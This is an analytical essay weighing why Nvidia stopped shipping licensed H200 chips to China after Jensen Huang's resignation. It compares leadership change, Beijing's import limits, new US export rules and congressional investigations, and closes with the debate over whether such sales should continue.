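The days were not equally likely, because a company in a crisis over China is more likely than usual to stop a sensitive line of business there. The chance could therefore be several times higher. However, the guidance weakly suggests that the last recorded sale came before 26 October, which would make the chance lower. Even a much higher figure would only show that the stop came after the resignation, not whether one caused the other.

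The change of leadership may have had more to do with the announcement than with the halt. Nvidia could have just repeated its usual sentence about assuming no revenue from China, but Kress added that the company was no longer shipping. Congress was demanding answers about Nvidia's chips in China, so it was useful to say publicly that shipments had stopped, even if they had stopped weeks earlier.

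### Had the new leadership changed its mind about China?

Caixin concluded that Nvidia's new management was markedly more cautious about the Chinese market now that Huang was gone. But its evidence is Kress's statement about Hopper chips. The argument is circular because Caixin infers the caution from the halt and then uses it to explain the halt.

The new board committee on export controls and Jones's remark about "national security dynamics" are better evidence, because they don't depend on the halt. They show that the board wanted investors and Washington to see it taking security seriously, but any board whose chief executive had just resigned amid spying allegations would have wanted that, whatever it intended to do about the H200.

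Other signs point to continuity. Huang had resigned over his personal conduct, and the board had not criticised his policy on China. Jones had been a director throughout Huang's time as chief executive. Kress had been finance chief while Nvidia sought the licences and made the sales, and her main message on the call was that little would change. It would have been odd for the company to reverse Huang's best-known political cause that week without mentioning it.

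### What the other explanations would lead one to expect

Beijing's import limits, the new US export rules and the investigations could each have stopped the shipments even if Nvidia's leadership had not changed. Each of the four possible causes should have left different evidence.

| Cause of the halt | Last shipment | Stock in Hong Kong | Sales could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leadership | After 11 November | No reason for a large stock before then | When Huang returned or a new chief executive chose to |
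| Beijing's import limits | When approvals ran out, quite possibly before November | Large before the resignation | When Beijing approved more imports |
| New US export rules | Around 15 November, or earlier if Nvidia saw them coming | No effect before mid-November | When Nvidia was sure the rules did not affect its H200 licences |
| Investigations | After 5 November, whoever was in charge | No effect before November, then little movement | When the investigations ended or eased |

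Since the date of the last shipment is unknown, the most useful evidence is the stock of H200s in Hong Kong. AsiaOne published Reuters' report that about 600,000 were waiting there on 6 November, one day before the first press report about Huang. A stock of that size takes months to build up, so the resignation can't explain it, and neither can a rule announced on 15 November or an investigation that became public that month. It is what one would expect if Beijing was letting in far fewer chips than Chinese companies wanted.

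However, Beijing's limits explain low sales better than a complete stop. Third-quarter sales probably came to less than half of the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve. If officials approved that many, Nvidia could have shipped more under the limit. The figure was a maximum, so the actual approvals may have run out sooner. But to explain the halt fully, China would also have had to stop granting approvals in the autumn, and press accounts of the halt don't report such a decision.

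Kress's silence also counts slightly against this explanation, since she had been willing to blame geopolitics a year earlier. But Nvidia would need Beijing's permission for any future sales, and criticising Chinese officials on a public call would not have helped.

### Could Washington's new rules have done it?

The rules of 15 November mostly concerned remote access to chips in third countries and, as far as anyone has reported, did not change existing H200 licences. A direct legal effect on the shipments is therefore unlikely, though an indirect effect is more plausible. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Licensed Hopper sales to China would bring in $9.6 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

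If Jefferies is right, Nvidia had about five or six times as much at stake in Southeast Asia and other markets as in its licensed sales to China. It would also need the Commerce Department's goodwill to get licences for some of those markets. Giving up those China sales to protect the larger business could make sense, and it would have made as much sense to Huang as to Kress.

There are reasons to doubt that Nvidia made this trade. The Trump administration had approved the H200 sales, so stopping them would not obviously please anyone who decided on licences. Nvidia also did not seem to be making sacrifices to limit the damage. Kress raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 two days after the rules came out, and pointed to the backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin.

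### The investigations as a common cause

The investigations explain the timing of the halt about as well as the change of leadership does, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The scandal over Huang and Alice Huang led to the resignation. It could also have led Nvidia to stop shipping to China, because every new delivery would have given its critics more to criticize. In that case, the resignation and the halt would have happened close together without one causing the other.

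If shipments stopped between 5 November, when the House committee first sought to interview Huang, and 11 November, that would suggest the investigations caused the halt rather than the change of leadership, because Huang was still in charge. A halt after 11 November would be consistent with either explanation.

The December hearings show some of the pressure. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its 3 December hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the committee he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Pete Ricketts, a Republican, questioned Huang's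 credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that another Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia.

Most of this concerned smuggled chips, whereas the H200s Nvidia shipped to China were licensed. That distinction may not have protected the company much politically. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had boosted profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and why the government had let him. That complaint applies to licensed sales as well as illegal ones. An executive preparing for such a hearing would have good reason not to send another shipment the week before.

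But investigations alone had not stopped the sales before. Caixin reported in a headline on 17 November that the US Justice and Commerce departments had investigated Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China well after that. If the investigations stopped the shipments, it was probably because they had become public and now involved the chief executive.

The White House was also much friendlier to Huang than Congress was. While Huang was out of office, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. Nvidia therefore had some political protection for continuing to sell under licences the administration had granted.

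### Two hypothetical cases

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the halt as one event with one cause, when the stop in shipments and the policy of not resuming them may have had different causes. The change of leadership caused the stop if the chips would have kept shipping without it, and it caused the policy if Nvidia would otherwise have resumed shipments once it could. Two hypothetical cases help to separate the two questions.

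If Huang had not resigned and Beijing had kept blocking most imports, Nvidia could have delivered only the small batches that Chinese officials approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have stayed there, and Nvidia would have had no reason to send more. The production stop earlier in 2026 suggests that Huang would have accepted this, however much he disliked it. So shipments could have fallen to a very low level without his resignation.

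The small batches are harder to judge. Huang might have fought to keep them going, while a cautious interim chief executive let them lapse. If so, the change of leadership accounts for the loss of those shipments, worth at most about $2.4 billion a quarter, on top of a much larger shortfall that Beijing had caused.

Suppose Kress stays in charge and Beijing grants Chinese companies their permits, while the American licences are still valid and the chips are already in Hong Kong. If Nvidia delivers the chips, it had no policy against resuming shipments, and Beijing was the real obstacle. If Nvidia refuses, Beijing can no longer be the reason, and the new leadership and the investigations would be obvious possible causes.

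It is not clear which of these would have happened. Kress had raised the prospect of large H20 sales in 2025, so she apparently had no objection to Chinese revenue. But approving a delivery worth perhaps $15 billion during a spying scandal would have been a very different decision from approving a few small batches. She would surely have taken it to the board, and the directors might well have told her to wait.

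Beijing did not allow H200 shipments while Kress was in charge, so Nvidia never had to decide whether to resume them. The change of leadership could therefore have caused a policy of not resuming, but nobody has shown that such a policy existed.

Huang's return offers a partial test. Shipments should have restarted some time after 23 November if his absence had caused the halt, but his return should have made little difference if Beijing's limits had caused it. Two weeks was too short to tell, and the continuing investigations could have kept shipments at zero on their own. A large Chinese approval with Huang in charge would be the most informative development. If Nvidia then shipped, Beijing's limits would look decisive. If it held back while Congress was still investigating, the investigations would be the likelier explanation, since Huang himself wants the sales.

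### Which explanation did observers favor?

Journalists were more willing than specialists to connect the halt with Huang's departure. Technopolis News wrote that Nvidia was "choosing to walk away" from an arrangement Huang had spent years defending, because it would rather lose the money than risk angering Washington. Its evidence was that the resignation, the new rules, the board committee and the halt had all come within a week. The article also says China had already been refusing most deliveries, which makes the halt look much less like a free choice.

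Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks few chips got into China because Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia. His explanation deserves more weight than the one based on timing, because Reuters' sources described the blocked imports before the resignation. But in his reported remarks, he didn't explain why Nvidia's shipments stopped altogether.

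The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried described both Huang's lobbying and Beijing's restrictions but did not attribute the halt to either. Press accounts quote no American or Chinese official on the reason for the halt.

Other commentators had written about Huang's exit before anyone outside the company knew of the halt. Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*, thought it could weaken the case in Washington for selling to China, where lawmakers were already pressing for tighter controls. His departure could plausibly matter in this way over months or years, as officials write new rules without his advice, but this can't explain a halt within five days under licences Nvidia already had.

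Chinese experts quoted in the state-owned Global Times blamed American politics for the resignation, saying that unproven spying allegations had eroded the independence of companies (Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*). If they would also blame political pressure for the halt, their view would be closer to the explanation that the investigations caused it than to the one that new leadership did. Global Times had an interest in blaming Washington and saying little about Beijing's own import limits.

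### Should Nvidia keep selling to China?

Most of the public argument about this predates the halt. In the April interview, Huang argued that China has plenty of electricity and is good at manufacturing, so if its companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will use larger numbers of their own. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and many of them write software for Nvidia's hardware. If they switch to Huawei, he said, their models will run best on Chinese chips. Many of those models are free for anyone to use, so developers in India, the Middle East or Africa who adopt them may end up buying Chinese hardware too. He pointed to Huawei's record year as a sign that this had begun.

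Patel replied that any additional computing power helps Chinese labs train better models and run more copies of them. He worried about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software. American companies had reached that level first, which gave them time to repair their systems before others could attack them. Patel also noted that Huawei's 910C chip has only a third to a half of the H200's performance. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many.

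They came closest to the central question when Patel asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market and yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang said that buyers take the only option they have when there is no better one. This explains why Huawei is growing, but in saying it Huang conceded that Huawei's chips are worse. Patel had the stronger argument, because the steep rise in mainland prices for H200 servers would be strange if Huawei's chips were an adequate replacement.

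Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Ng that tighter controls would put more pressure on China in the short term, and that domestic chips could not soon match Nvidia's. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's Foreign Ministry, told Ng he expected tighter controls to strengthen the people in China who want to stop buying American chips, and to benefit Chinese chipmakers. A long halt could therefore slow Chinese AI for a few years and leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor afterwards. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends mostly on how much the next few years matter.

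Two weeks after the interview, the economics writer Noah Smith judged in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) that export controls were holding back Chinese AI. People who share that view and want the controls to work had reason to welcome the halt. According to Technopolis News, the H200 arrangement had infuriated China hawks, who wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power.

Warren instead objected that Nvidia was favoring Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips. This objection applies to newly made H200s, but hardly to the ones already in Hong Kong.

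A halt to licensed sales would not cut China off from Nvidia. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around Nvidia chips that the United States had restricted. One argument for selling openly is that legal sales come with testing and named customers. But H200 sales would do little to reduce demand for smuggled servers with Blackwell chips, which were better and for which sellers asked far more.

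The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks Chinese labs may also have trained models on Blackwell chips at data centers outside China. If the November rules prevent that, each H200 in China will matter more to Chinese labs, which would strengthen both the security case for the halt and the commercial case for ending it.

Beijing's policy weakens Huang's argument more than anything Patel said. Huang wanted to sell in China so that its developers would stay with Nvidia, but Chinese officials rationed the H200 to prevent that and reserved it for training. Nvidia was therefore supplying the computing power that China found hardest to replace, while Huawei and its domestic rivals kept much of the market that Huang hoped to win. His case for selling would be considerably stronger if Beijing let Chinese companies buy as many H200s as they wanted.
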